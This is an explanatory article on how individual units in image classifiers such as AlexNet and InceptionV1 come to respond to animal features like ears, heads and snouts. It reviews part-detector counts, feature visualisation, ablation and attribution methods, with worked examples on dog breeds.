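# Units that respond to animal features in image classifiers

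## What a unit in an image classifier is and how its response is tested

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "teapot". Nearly all accurate classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled photographs sets the adjustable numbers in these chains, called weights. Researchers regularly find components in trained networks that respond strongly to ears, snouts or feathers and weakly to most other things, even though nobody wrote descriptions of these features into the program. Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs that contains a very large number of dogs.

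### A beagle, from pixels to a label

InceptionV1, which many papers call GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Its input is a colour photograph, of a beagle for example, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The network receives the photograph as 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and processes them in a series of steps called layers.

The first layer is a convolution. It has 64 small grids of weights, and each grid covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which makes 147 weights. The program lays a grid over one corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, and adds up the products plus a constant. Then it shifts the grid two pixels along and repeats the sum, until the grid has passed over the whole photograph. If a grid has positive weights on its left half and negative ones on its right, the sum comes out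 large wherever a bright area has a dark area to its right, for instance where the white stripe on the beagle's face meets brown fur. On an evenly painted wall the sum is near zero. The next step, ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero. For grid k at position (x, y), the result is

a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(i, j, c) · p(2x + i, 2y + j, c))

where p stands for the pixel values, w_k for the weights, b_k for the constant, and the sum runs over the grid's rows, columns and colours. The number a_k(x, y) is an activation.

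One grid therefore yields a map of 112 by 112 activations, one for each position where it was applied. Here, a "unit" is the whole channel, meaning one grid of weights together with its map. Papers also call a unit a neuron or a filter, and *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, applies the word "unit" to anything from a single position in a map to an entire layer. For animal features the channel makes the most sense, because all 12,544 positions share the same weights. A network with an ear detector applies it everywhere in the photograph, so it would be odd to count an ear at the top left and an ear at the bottom right as separate findings. When researchers want one number per photograph for a unit, they usually take the largest activation in its map, or the average.

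Later layers repeat the procedure with the previous layer's maps in place of the three colours. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Each unit has a receptive field, the area of the photograph that can affect one of its activations. This field is 7 pixels wide in the first layer and grows until it can cover the entire dog in the last layers. *Learned Features* reports that units usually progress from edges and simple textures through more complex patterns to objects and their parts. An ear detector has to come fairly late because an ear is too big for a 7-pixel window and the detector needs to build on fur and outline detectors.

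The last convolutional layer turns the beagle image into 1,024 maps of 7 by 7 activations. The network averages each map to a single number, then computes a weighted sum of the 1,024 averages for each class, called the class's logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "beagle" is 1 higher than the logit for "English foxhound", the network rates beagle about 2.7 times as probable. A unit that adds a little to one of these logits and nothing to the other can change the network's answer.

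A feature need not occupy a single unit. At each position, a layer outputs a list of activations, and the next layer works with weighted sums of that list. Any such weighted combination (0.8 of one unit plus 0.6 of another, say) is a direction in the layer, and a network can use a direction as easily as a unit. Units are still better places to look for features than random directions. *Learned Features* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the channels of a late layer with an equal number of random mixtures of them, while keeping the network's classification performance the same. Fewer of the mixtures than of the original channels matched a nameable concept. Well-chosen directions may be better still, and researchers train a second kind of network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them.

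### Four networks

AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It has five convolutional layers followed by three layers whose units have no position, because each unit takes input from the entire previous layer. InceptionV1 won in 2014 with a deeper design that runs grids of several sizes side by side. ResNet, from Microsoft in 2015, adds the input of each block of layers to its output, which made it practical to train networks more than a hundred layers deep. The vision transformer, from Google in 2020, uses little convolution.

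Networks improved quickly in the early years. The competition measured top-five error, the share of photographs for which the right label is not among a network's five highest-ranked labels. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report an error of 16.4% for AlexNet, 26.2% for the runner-up to AlexNet, and 6.7% for InceptionV1.

A vision transformer first cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes where the patch was. A common version uses 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid, each 16 pixels wide, and 768 numbers per token. The network also adds a summary token (called the "class token" or "CLS" in papers), which belongs to no patch and starts out identical for every photograph. In each layer, attention updates every token with a weighted mix of all the tokens. The weights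 in this mix depend on what the tokens contain. A small network then processes each token separately, with the same weights at every patch. In the standard design, the logits come from the summary token alone.

A unit in a transformer is one entry in these lists, and its activations across the 196 patches form a map much like a convolutional one. Interpreting this map takes more care because attention connects all the patches from the first layer on. A high activation at the patch with the ear may therefore depend partly on the dog's feet or the lawn. Activations in the summary token have no location in the image.

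### ImageNet and its dogs

The full ImageNet dataset holds about 14 million photographs, but the name usually refers to the subset used in the competition, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organisers replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions.

ImageNet has 118 classes for domestic dog breeds, close to 12% of all its classes. In the class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, they run from Chihuahua, number 151, to Mexican hairless, number 268. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) also count 118 in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, and they had a dog-show judge check the hard cases. Russakovsky and colleagues give the number as 120. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) lists "Dogs (130)", which would fit if the count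 continued down the list through the wolves, wild dogs, hyena and foxes.

For each photograph, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the correct class, and then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A network with no information gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of 1/1,000, so its loss is ln 1,000, or 6.9. A network that recognises dogs perfectly but cannot tell one breed from another can do no better than give each of the 118 breeds a probability of 1/118, for a loss of ln 118, or 4.8. Recognising a dog therefore removes less than a third of the loss on dog photographs. The rest falls only if some units respond more to certain breeds than to others.

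A unit for drooping ears helps narrow down the class, because beagles have such ears and huskies do not. But it can't identify the breed by itself. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts look-alike classes into groups, and its group for beagles, hounds, pointers, spaniels and setters has 27 members. A network that narrowed an image down to this group and then guessed at random among its members would still have a loss of 3.3. The network needs another feature, such as leg length, to separate a beagle from a basset, whose ears also droop.

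People who built breed classifiers by hand already thought body parts looked promising. In *Fine-grained Categorization*, Göring, Freytag and colleagues (2013) describe their entry to a 2012 contest on 120 dog categories. The task was difficult because different breeds of husky look nearly the same, while Great Danes differ widely in coat colour. Their program searched each photograph for two eyes and a nose, represented as three circles in a triangle, and computed a separate description of the head it found. Shape features from the whole photograph scored 19.3% on mean average precision, where 100% is perfect. Features from the head alone scored 7.3%, and all the features together scored 25.2%. They credit the head detector with a significant improvement, though the combined score also includes colour and texture. The detector failed on dark fur, in poor light and on dogs that faced away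 from the camera.

Networks trained on ImageNet are comparatively good at distinguishing similar categories, such as breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues compared a trained human annotator with InceptionV1 on 1,500 photographs. The human made fewer errors overall (5.1% against 6.8%), but confusions between similar categories made up 37% of the human's errors and only 7% of the network's. Both were allowed five guesses per photograph, which makes these distinctions easier. Shankar and colleagues point out that ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a classifier that answers with all five is always right about turtles. With stricter scoring, they still found that people lose the most accuracy on animals, while networks' errors are spread more evenly. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best models had by then overtaken the best human across all classes, and puts that person's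 accuracy at 99.0% on objects and 95.4% on organisms. Breeds remain difficult for networks, however. *ImageNet-X*, which annotates photographs by factors such as pose and lighting, lists texture, occlusion and subcategory differences, including breed, as the factors most associated with models' mistakes.

The labels also contain errors. Shankar and colleagues argue that the dog labels are fairly reliable because they derive from captions that the dog's owner often wrote. Labels for wild animals are less reliable. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick worked with ecologists and found wrong labels on 12% of the validation photographs across 269 wild-animal classes. Such errors can distort the results when a bird unit is judged by whether its activations agree with the labels.

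### What counts as evidence about a unit

A claim that a unit late in InceptionV1 detects drooping ears has two parts. Drooping ears must be what activates the unit, and the network must make some use of the unit when it classifies dogs. Evidence for one part can be weak evidence for the other.

The easiest check is to look at the unit's top-activating images. A researcher runs the network on a large set of photographs, sorts them by the unit's activation and inspects the first few. The activation map shows roughly where in each photograph the response was strongest, but features that often appear together can be hard to separate. *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top images all show a dog and a tennis ball. The channel may respond to either, or only to both together. Similarly, if the ear unit's top nine images all showed beagles from the left on grass, the unit might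 be responding to some other feature of beagles, the viewing angle or the grass rather than the ear. Testing it on lop-eared rabbits and on beagles with their ears out of frame would help to decide. Nine images out of 50,000 also show only the extreme end of the unit's range, and its moderate activations could come from something with no ears at all.

Feature visualisation generates a picture instead of using photographs. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation as far as possible. If the picture fills up with drooping ears and contains no grass or legs, then ear-like shapes are enough to activate the unit, and the beagle-on-a-lawn explanation becomes much less plausible. The method's weakness is that its pictures resemble nothing in the training set. Without constraints they tend to look like noise, and the researcher's choice of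 constraints affects what appears. Many of the pictures are also hard to describe, and *Learned Features* notes that some suggest little more than that the unit needs yellow. A picture of the strongest response also may not show everything else that activates the unit.

Neither method tests whether the classifier uses the unit's output, which is the second half of the claim. A unit could respond perfectly to ears while later layers give its output almost no weight. In an ablation test, the researcher sets the unit's activations to zero everywhere, runs the classifier again and records which answers change. If accuracy falls on beagles and bassets but holds steady on huskies and teapots, the network was relying on that unit for hounds. The test doesn't show why the unit was useful, since removing a grass detector could also lower accuracy on beagles if most of them were photographed on lawns.

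A null result from ablation is hard to interpret because other units may carry the same information. *Learned Features* reports that an automatic labelling method matched 95 channels of VGG, an Oxford network from 2014, to dogs, 91 of them in a single layer. With that much overlap, removing one dog unit might have little effect even if dog units as a group were indispensable. Ablation can also overstate a unit's importance. Setting one unit to zero while its neighbours respond normally can produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training, and some of the damage may come from those combinations rather than from the loss of information about, say, an ear.

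## Ear, muzzle and head detectors counted in AlexNet

In the early 2010s, several well-known papers reported units that respond to cat faces, dog faces and birds' legs. Most of the evidence was pictures of a few units' strongest responses, which didn't show how common such units are or how reliably they respond. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016; journal version 2018), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari tried to answer both questions by counting such units. They measured how well AlexNet's units could locate each of 105 labelled parts.

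### The cat-face neuron and the dog-face units

The best-known early example is *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011). Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Stanford and Google trained a network on one unlabeled frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Each stage learned to reconstruct its input from its activations, under a penalty that kept most activations small. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

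To look for a cat neuron, Le and colleagues mixed 10,000 pictures of cat faces with 18,409 pictures of other things. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated the cats from the rest. The best neuron classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly (74.6% in one of the paper's tables). A program that always answers "no cat" would score 64.8%, since cats made up about a third of the test set, so the neuron made a little over a quarter fewer errors than that program. Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold using the same pictures they scored it on, which somewhat inflates the figure.

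Training clearly produced a neuron that responded to cats, since the best neuron in the same network before training reached only 66.0%. But the cat neuron was a weak detector. The network did not share weights between positions, so the neuron had its own weights for its own area of the picture and was not a channel.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a close relative of AlexNet on ImageNet's labels. For a random selection of units, they found the nine strongest responses in the validation photographs. They then set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, tracing each response back to the pixels to produce a picture of the pattern that caused it. One unit in layer 4 responded most strongly to dog faces, and another to birds' legs. Some units in layer 5 responded to entire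 dogs in various poses. The nine photographs for another layer 5 unit seemed to have nothing in common, but the traced pictures showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

They also ran two tests on dogs. In the first, they moved a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the activation of the strongest layer 5 unit fell, as did the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". This is good evidence that both the unit and the answer depended on the face in that photograph. In another photograph, however, the strongest unit responded to faces while the network's answer depended mainly on a dog.

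For the second test, Zeiler and Fergus masked the same feature, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs facing the camera to see whether the same activations rose or fell each time. On their measure of disagreement, where lower means more consistent, layer 5 scored between 0.067 and 0.079 for eyes and noses and 0.107 for random patches. Layer 5 therefore seems to represent a dog's eye in a similar way from one dog to the next. The gap almost disappeared in layer 7, and they suggest this may be because the upper layers are separating breeds. But the test used only five photographs and measured the layer as a whole, so it can't show that any single unit is an eye detector.

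Most such work relies on a person's judgment of what the pictures show. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, lists this as a major limitation because the people judging usually invented the method.

### How a unit becomes a part detector

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs with hand-drawn outlines around the parts of animals, people, vehicles and household objects. They dropped very small and very rare parts, which left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. The animals among them were birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep.

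Their main network was a version of AlexNet fine-tuned (trained further) for object detection, which means drawing a box around each object and naming it. It distinguishes 20 kinds of object, including cats and horses, but not breeds. For the test, they cropped each animal out of its photograph with a narrow margin, leaving very little background for a unit to respond to, and stretched the crop to a fixed size.

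To test whether a unit in layer 5 detects cats' ears, for example, we start with the unit's activation map for each cat. Every peak in the map, however low, counts as a guess that an ear is at that position, scored by the activation there. At this stage, the guess covers the peak's whole receptive field, a square that takes in most of the cat.

A regressor, a small formula fitted to examples, then turns the square into a tighter box. The researchers fitted a separate one for every pairing of a unit with a part. Its inputs are the position of the peak and the nine activations at and around it, and its outputs are the centre, width and height of the predicted ear box. For each of these outputs, the fitting procedure looks for the weights w that minimise

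Σ a_k (t_k − w · γ_k)²

where γ_k is the list of inputs for peak k, t_k is the correct value and a_k is the activation, so that strong peaks count for more. If a unit actually responds to foreheads, and the ear is always a little above and to the left, the regressor can learn that offset. The unit then gets credit as an ear detector. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues accept this, on the grounds that a response at a consistent distance from the part is still a response to the part.

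A guess counts as correct if its box's overlap with a real ear's box is at least 0.4 of the total area the two boxes cover. For boxes of equal size, the overlap must be about 57% of each box. To score a unit, the researchers rank its guesses from all the cat crops by activation and work down the list. At each point, precision is the share of guesses so far that were correct, and recall is the share of all ears found so far. Average precision summarises precision across the levels of recall, and a perfect score is 100. A unit's score falls if it responds to paws as strongly as to ears, which lowers precision, or if it responds to only a few of the ears, which lowers recall.

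One unit might respond to ears seen from the front and another to ears seen from the side, so the last step is to search for good combinations of units. A genetic algorithm starts with 200 random combinations of about five units each. It scores each combination by the average precision of its pooled guesses, recombines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats this for 100 generations. Averaged over all 105 parts, the resulting combinations scored 24.2 in layer 5, compared with 19.0 for the best single units. Pooling the units with the highest individual scores gave 18.8, because those units tended to respond to the same view of the part. Pooling all 256 units gave 9.2, because irrelevant units add many wrong guesses.

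### Good on heads, poor on ears

The scores for individual animal parts vary widely. In this table of average precision, the layer 1 column is useful as a baseline.

| Part | Best unit, layer 1 | Best unit, layer 5 | Best combination, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 (10 units) |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 20.3 (10 units) |
| Cat eye | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 (4 units) |
| Cow head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 (34 units) |
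| Cow muzzle | 3.4 | 16.7 | 26.2 (22 units) |
| Cow torso | 43.1 | 65.2 | 78.8 (42 units) |
| Horse head | 5.4 | 16.1 | 27.7 (22 units) |
| Horse ear | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 (4 units) |
| Horse leg | 6.3 | 23.4 | 33.0 (14 units) |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 (29 units) |

AlexNet has a fairly good cat-head unit. Its best cat-ear unit is much weaker, and adding nine more units barely helps. Almost nothing in the network detects horses' ears. No single unit detects cow heads well, but 34 units together reach 41.7, so the information seems to be spread across them.

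Even layer 1 scores well on torsos. Its units cover 11 by 11 pixels and respond to simple things like edges and colours, so they can't recognise a cow's torso, yet the best one scores 43.1. The regressor probably accounts for most of that score, because a cropped cow nearly always has its torso in the middle and a large box there will often be correct. It must also account for some of the layer 5 torso score. The cat head score rises from 16.8 in layer 1 to 53.9 in layer 5, which is better evidence that layer 5 has learned something about a part.

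Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say that a part "emerges" if the best combination in layer 5 scores above 30. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerge. Cat heads, cow heads, horse legs and both torsos in the table pass, while the ears, the muzzle and the horse's head fail. The researchers call 34 a modest number because the test was made easier by the cropping, the fitted boxes, the chosen combinations and the use of photographs that the network had already seen in training. If wrong guesses are ignored and a combination only has to find more than half of the examples of a part, 71 parts pass. Many combinations therefore find the part but also respond to many other things.

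Large parts scored much higher than small ones, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's score and its size relative to the whole object. Part of this correlation may come from the measurement, since small boxes are harder to hit. Neighbouring positions in the layer 5 map are 16 pixels apart in the input, and an error of that size matters far more for an ear than for a torso. However, people's heads and bicycle wheels still score around 60, though they take up only about a fifth of the object.

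The count may also miss some detectors because of how the parts are labelled. PASCAL-Part has a label for a dog's ear but no separate one for a drooping ear. A unit that responded to every drooping ear and no upright one would miss many labelled ears and score poorly, even though it would be very useful for telling a beagle from a husky.

These figures come from the network fine-tuned for detection. Plain AlexNet, trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, averaged 23.2 over all parts in layer 5, against 24.2 for the fine-tuned version. In layers 3 and 4, the plain classifier scored slightly higher. ImageNet classification therefore seems to be enough to produce most of these detectors. An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, such as beaches and kitchens, scored only 18.1.

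### Which units match a part, and which ones matter

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked what share of the units respond to any part at all. For each of the 256 units in layer 5 and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator looked at the ten photographs that produced the strongest activations, with the responding areas highlighted. If the highlighted areas covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten, the annotator named it. Two experts shared the work and gave the same type of answer on 79% of the questions they both saw.

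On average, 18 of the 256 units (7%) matched a part of a given kind of object. Another 3% matched background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, such as a colour, the area between a dog's eyes and nose, or a bird's legs and beak together. Nearly all the rest matched nothing that the annotators could name. Since the 7% is an average per kind of object, the share of units that match a part of at least one kind could be higher. One polysemantic unit matched wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

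To find out which units the network relies on, the researchers ablated one unit at a time and measured how much the correct class's score fell on average across all photographs of that class. They counted a unit as important for a class if the fall was more than two standard deviations, calculated across the 256 units. About nine units per class counted as important, and 40% of them matched a part, compared with 7% of all units.

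The number nine depends heavily on the cut-off. If the 256 falls were random noise in a bell curve around zero, about six would exceed two standard deviations. A test on groups of units is more convincing. The average class score was 69.2 with the network intact. Setting the nine or so important units to zero together lowered it by 48.6 points, while setting all the others to zero, nearly 250 units, lowered it by only 28.8. A handful of units therefore accounts for much of the score for each class, and part detectors are heavily overrepresented among them. This network had no breeds to separate, so the test can't show whether part detectors help to distinguish similar breeds.

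Most of the important units for cats responded to areas of the head. Those for horses responded mainly to the legs and other parts of the body, and very few responded to the head. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues checked this by blacking out one part at a time in the photographs. Hiding the head greatly lowered the score for cats. For horses, hiding the torso had the largest effect, and hiding the legs had some effect. They offer two explanations. People tend to photograph pets in close-up, which cuts off the body, but they photograph horses whole. Horses' torsos also look much alike, while dogs' torsos vary with breed and size.

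Blacking out a torso hides a large part of the horse, and the correlation between a part's size and the damage from hiding it was 0.87. The outline of the hidden part also stays visible. Removing units avoids both problems and gave the same contrast between cats and horses, so the contrast is probably real.

### Why ten top images suggest more detectors

Annotators judged that 59 of the 105 labelled parts had a matching unit, compared with 34 by average precision. Both counts used the same network and layer, but the annotators' count considered less of each unit's behaviour. An annotator who sees ten cat ears writes "ear" without seeing the hundreds of other ears that produced a weak response, or the paws slightly lower in the ranking. Average precision accounts for both and also requires an accurately placed box.

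Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...?*, recorded the activations of AlexNet units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. For one unit in the sixth layer, 59 of the 60 strongest responses were to Monarch butterflies. But those 59 were less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs, and another 72 Monarch photographs produced an activation of zero. Above the threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs showed something other than a Monarch.

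That last figure is not as bad as it sounds, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch. Even a unit that stayed below the threshold for nine-tenths of the other photographs would produce mostly false alarms. Gale and colleagues also tested for whole classes, so a unit that responded to a wing pattern could fail their test and still be a decent part detector. Their main point still holds, because the unit missed most of the butterflies at that level of activation even though its top sixty images were nearly perfect. In another of their examples, volunteers who looked at synthetic images for a layer 5 unit agreed that they showed dogs, and the photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

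Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest another reason for the earlier optimism. Part detectors are common among the units that matter most for a class, so researchers who focus on those units will see many part detectors. This can't fully explain the dog faces in Zeiler and Fergus's figure, because they chose its units at random.

### Counts in later networks

AlexNet was four years old by 2016, and the only deeper design Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested the same way was VGG16, the 16-layer version of VGG. VGG16 averaged 26.1 after extra training for detection, slightly above AlexNet, but scored 22.1 as a plain classifier, slightly below AlexNet.

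Counts for other networks mostly use a different method. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) keeps only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations and compares the areas where they occur, pixel by pixel, with outlined concepts, some of which come from PASCAL-Part. A unit counts as a detector if the overlap exceeds 0.04, a tenth of the 0.4 that an ear box needed, but each unit is tested alone and without a regressor. The labels also merge species, so a cat's leg and a horse's leg are both "leg". ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) adds DenseNet, which has many extra connections between layers, and ranks it between ResNet and VGG. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) applies the method to AlexNet, InceptionV1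 and ResNet-50, including versions trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. These counts include objects, colours and textures as well as parts, so none of them can be compared directly with AlexNet's 34 out of 105.

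## Floppy-ear units in InceptionV1 and the Labrador label

The counts for AlexNet could not be used to identify a detector for floppy ears, because the part labels did not distinguish between kinds of ear. Researchers at Google found such detectors in InceptionV1 without using part labels. They generated a synthetic picture for every unit in the network's later layers, noticed that several showed floppy ears, and estimated how much a unit of this kind contributed to the label "Labrador retriever".

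### Growing a picture from noise

Feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture, which is the reverse of training. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes how to do this for InceptionV1.

The program fills an image with random noise, runs the network on it and reads off the unit's activation. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. A single pass backwards through the network yields all these rates together. Finally, the program moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

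p ← p + η · ∂J/∂p

where p stands for the pixel values, η for the step size and J for the quantity to maximise. For the pictures in their article, the researchers repeated this 2,560 times.

J, the quantity being maximised, is usually the unit's activation across its whole map, so the picture fills with copies of whatever the unit responds to. Using the activation at a single position gives a single copy. J can also be the logit for a class such as "beagle", which produces the picture that scores highest for that class. The researchers got worse pictures when they maximised the class's probability instead. The usual explanation is that the program can raise the probability of "beagle" by lowering the logits of the other 999 classes, without making the picture look more like a beagle.

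### Why the picture needs constraints

Running the procedure exactly as described produces fine, meaningless speckle that still activates the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why, but they think layers that skip positions cause much of the problem.

InceptionV1's first layer, for example, moves a grid 7 pixels wide in steps of two, so along any row the grid covers every other pixel four times and the pixels in between only three times. In two dimensions, some pixels fall under 16 placements of the grid and others under 9. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from all the placements that cover it, so it tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a regular pattern unrelated to ears. Max pooling makes this worse because only the largest value in each block reaches the next layer, so the other values get no gradient. Over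 thousands of optimization steps, these patterns build up in the picture.

The speckle also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate pixel changes that make a network misclassify them. A late unit's activation depends on tens of thousands of pixel values, so tiny changes to each of them in the right direction add up to a large change in the activation. Ordinary photographs almost never contain such a pattern, so training does little to reduce the network's sensitivity to it.

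Researchers therefore restrict what the program can draw. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount from J that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it lowers J more for speckled pictures than for smooth ones. Blurring the picture at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress sharp edges, including the outline of an ear.

Jitter avoids that problem by shifting the picture by a random number of pixels before each step. A one-pixel shift disrupts speckle that depends on exact alignment with the grid but leaves an ear recognizable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

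The researchers also made the program describe a picture as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, and adjust the strength of each wave instead of the individual pixels. With suitable scaling, the fine waves no longer grow faster than the broad ones. This changes which pictures the program reaches first, but not which picture would score highest. The researchers could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different results.

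A stronger constraint is to generate the picture with a second network trained to produce realistic photographs. This gives the most lifelike results, but makes it unclear which details come from the unit. A generator trained on many photographs of dogs might produce a complete ear for a unit that needs only a curved edge to activate.

Even a clear picture shows only one way to activate a unit. The first picture generated for unit 143 in layer 4a contained eyes and downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several pictures at once and added a term to J that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but the fur texture remained. The photographs that activated the unit were consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. The unit therefore responds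 mostly to fur, though the first picture alone would have suggested a head detector. The extra term can also introduce unrelated details. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give eyes as their example, so an eye in one of these pictures is weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes. Later experiments tested how much synthetic images mislead people.

### Animal units from layer to layer

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* has pictures for all the units in nine layers of InceptionV1, from 3a to 5b. The units in 3a and 3b respond to textures. Layer 4a has units for dog eyes and birds, 4c for dogs on a leash, and 4d for dog snouts, primates and snake heads. In 4e, according to the researchers, many units distinguish between particular animal species, though a unit for turtle shells also responds to fretted musical instruments. Some units in 4d and 4e respond to unrelated things, such as one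 in 4e for cats, foxes and cars.

The researchers chose these names by interpreting the pictures, and they highlight only about four examples per layer. The appendix is good evidence that InceptionV1 has units of this kind, but it does not give the share of units in 4d that respond to animal parts, whereas the AlexNet count gave that share for layer 5.

The network computes the logits directly from 5b, the last of these layers, but the pictures for 5b are mostly collages that make no sense to a viewer. To explain a label in terms of ears and snouts, a researcher therefore has to use an earlier layer with clearer pictures and work out how its units affect the logits.

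### Several kinds of floppy ear

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) works mainly with layer 4d of InceptionV1. It starts with a tool called a semantic dictionary, which lists the units with the highest activations at a chosen position in a photograph and shows each unit's synthetic picture beside its activation. A reader who points at a puppy's ear can then see a picture of a floppy ear rather than just a unit number.

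The researchers found that InceptionV1 has more than one floppy-ear detector. The units appear to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it. The researchers therefore argue against replacing the pictures with words, because the label "floppy ear" would make different units look identical.

The differences could help the network distinguish between breeds with drooping ears, such as beagles, bassets and spaniels. But the evidence for these preferences consists of pictures produced by optimisation. The article gives no count of these units and no tests on photographs sorted by ear length. Some of the variation between two pictures could also come from the optimisation, which starts from different noise each time and tends to find only one of the shapes that activate a unit.

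The weak ear detectors in AlexNet don't contradict the finding, because that test counted all ears as one part. Scoring InceptionV1's ear units on photographs labeled by ear type would help settle how good they are.

### From an ear to a Labrador

To estimate how much a unit contributed to a label, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues multiplied its activation by the rate at which the class's logit rises with that activation. If z_c is the logit for class c, the attribution of unit k to that class is

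A(k, c) = Σ a_k(x, y) · ∂z_c/∂a_k(x, y)

where the sum runs over all positions in the unit's map. The formula treats the logit as a straight-line function of the activation. On that assumption, A(k, c) is the amount by which the logit would fall if the unit's activations all dropped to zero, so attribution is a cheap estimate of what an ablation would do. One backward pass gives the attributions of every unit to one class, while ablating the units one at a time would take hundreds of runs.

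The example photograph shows a puppy and a kitten. An interactive figure in the article compares the evidence for "Labrador retriever" with the evidence for "tiger cat", unit by unit. In a Google blog post announcing the article under the same title, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) write that the network detects a floppy ear, which raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

Some invented numbers show what such an attribution means for the final answer. Suppose that an ear unit has an activation of 3 at the puppy's ear and zero everywhere else. Its gradient is +0.5 for the Labrador logit and −0.2 for the tiger cat logit. The unit then adds 1.5 to the Labrador logit and takes 0.6 from the tiger cat logit, so the difference between them moves by

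3 × (0.5 − (−0.2)) = 2.1

in the Labrador's favour. Softmax turns a difference of 2.1 into a factor of e^2.1, or about 8. If the network would otherwise have rated the two classes as equally probable, it now rates the Labrador eight times as probable as the cat.

If the ear unit's gradient for the beagle logit is +0.45, the difference between the Labrador and beagle logits changes by only 3 × (0.5 − 0.45) = 0.15. This multiplies the odds of Labrador over beagle by 1.16, so if the two breeds had been equally likely, the odds would now be about 54 to 46. The ear unit is strong evidence for both breeds but barely helps distinguish them, so the classifier has to tell them apart using other units.

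Another ear unit might distinguish the Labrador from the beagle. If a unit for longer ears had an activation of 2, with gradients of +0.1 for the Labrador logit and +0.6 for the beagle logit, it would shift the difference between the logits by 1.0 towards the beagle, which multiplies the ratio of the beagle's probability to the Labrador's by 2.7. The ear units in InceptionV1 may work together in this way, since they seem to respond to ears of different length and droop. Comparing attributions for two floppy-eared breeds would be a much better test than comparing a Labrador with a cat, which can't confirm this because almost any floppy-ear unit would favour the dog.

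Adding up a unit's contributions over all positions also hides where in the photograph they came from, and adding up over all units at one position hides which units contributed. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorisation to group units that tend to be active in the same places, and computed attributions for the groups. For the puppy-and-kitten photograph, they used six groups in layer 4d. Two of these each raise the Labrador logit by about 3.75 and lower the tiger cat logit, one by 0.5 and the other by 0.3. Another group lowers the Labrador logit by 2.1 and raises the tiger cat logit by 0.8. The researchers have to recompute the groups for every photograph, so a group, unlike a unit, is not a fixed detector.

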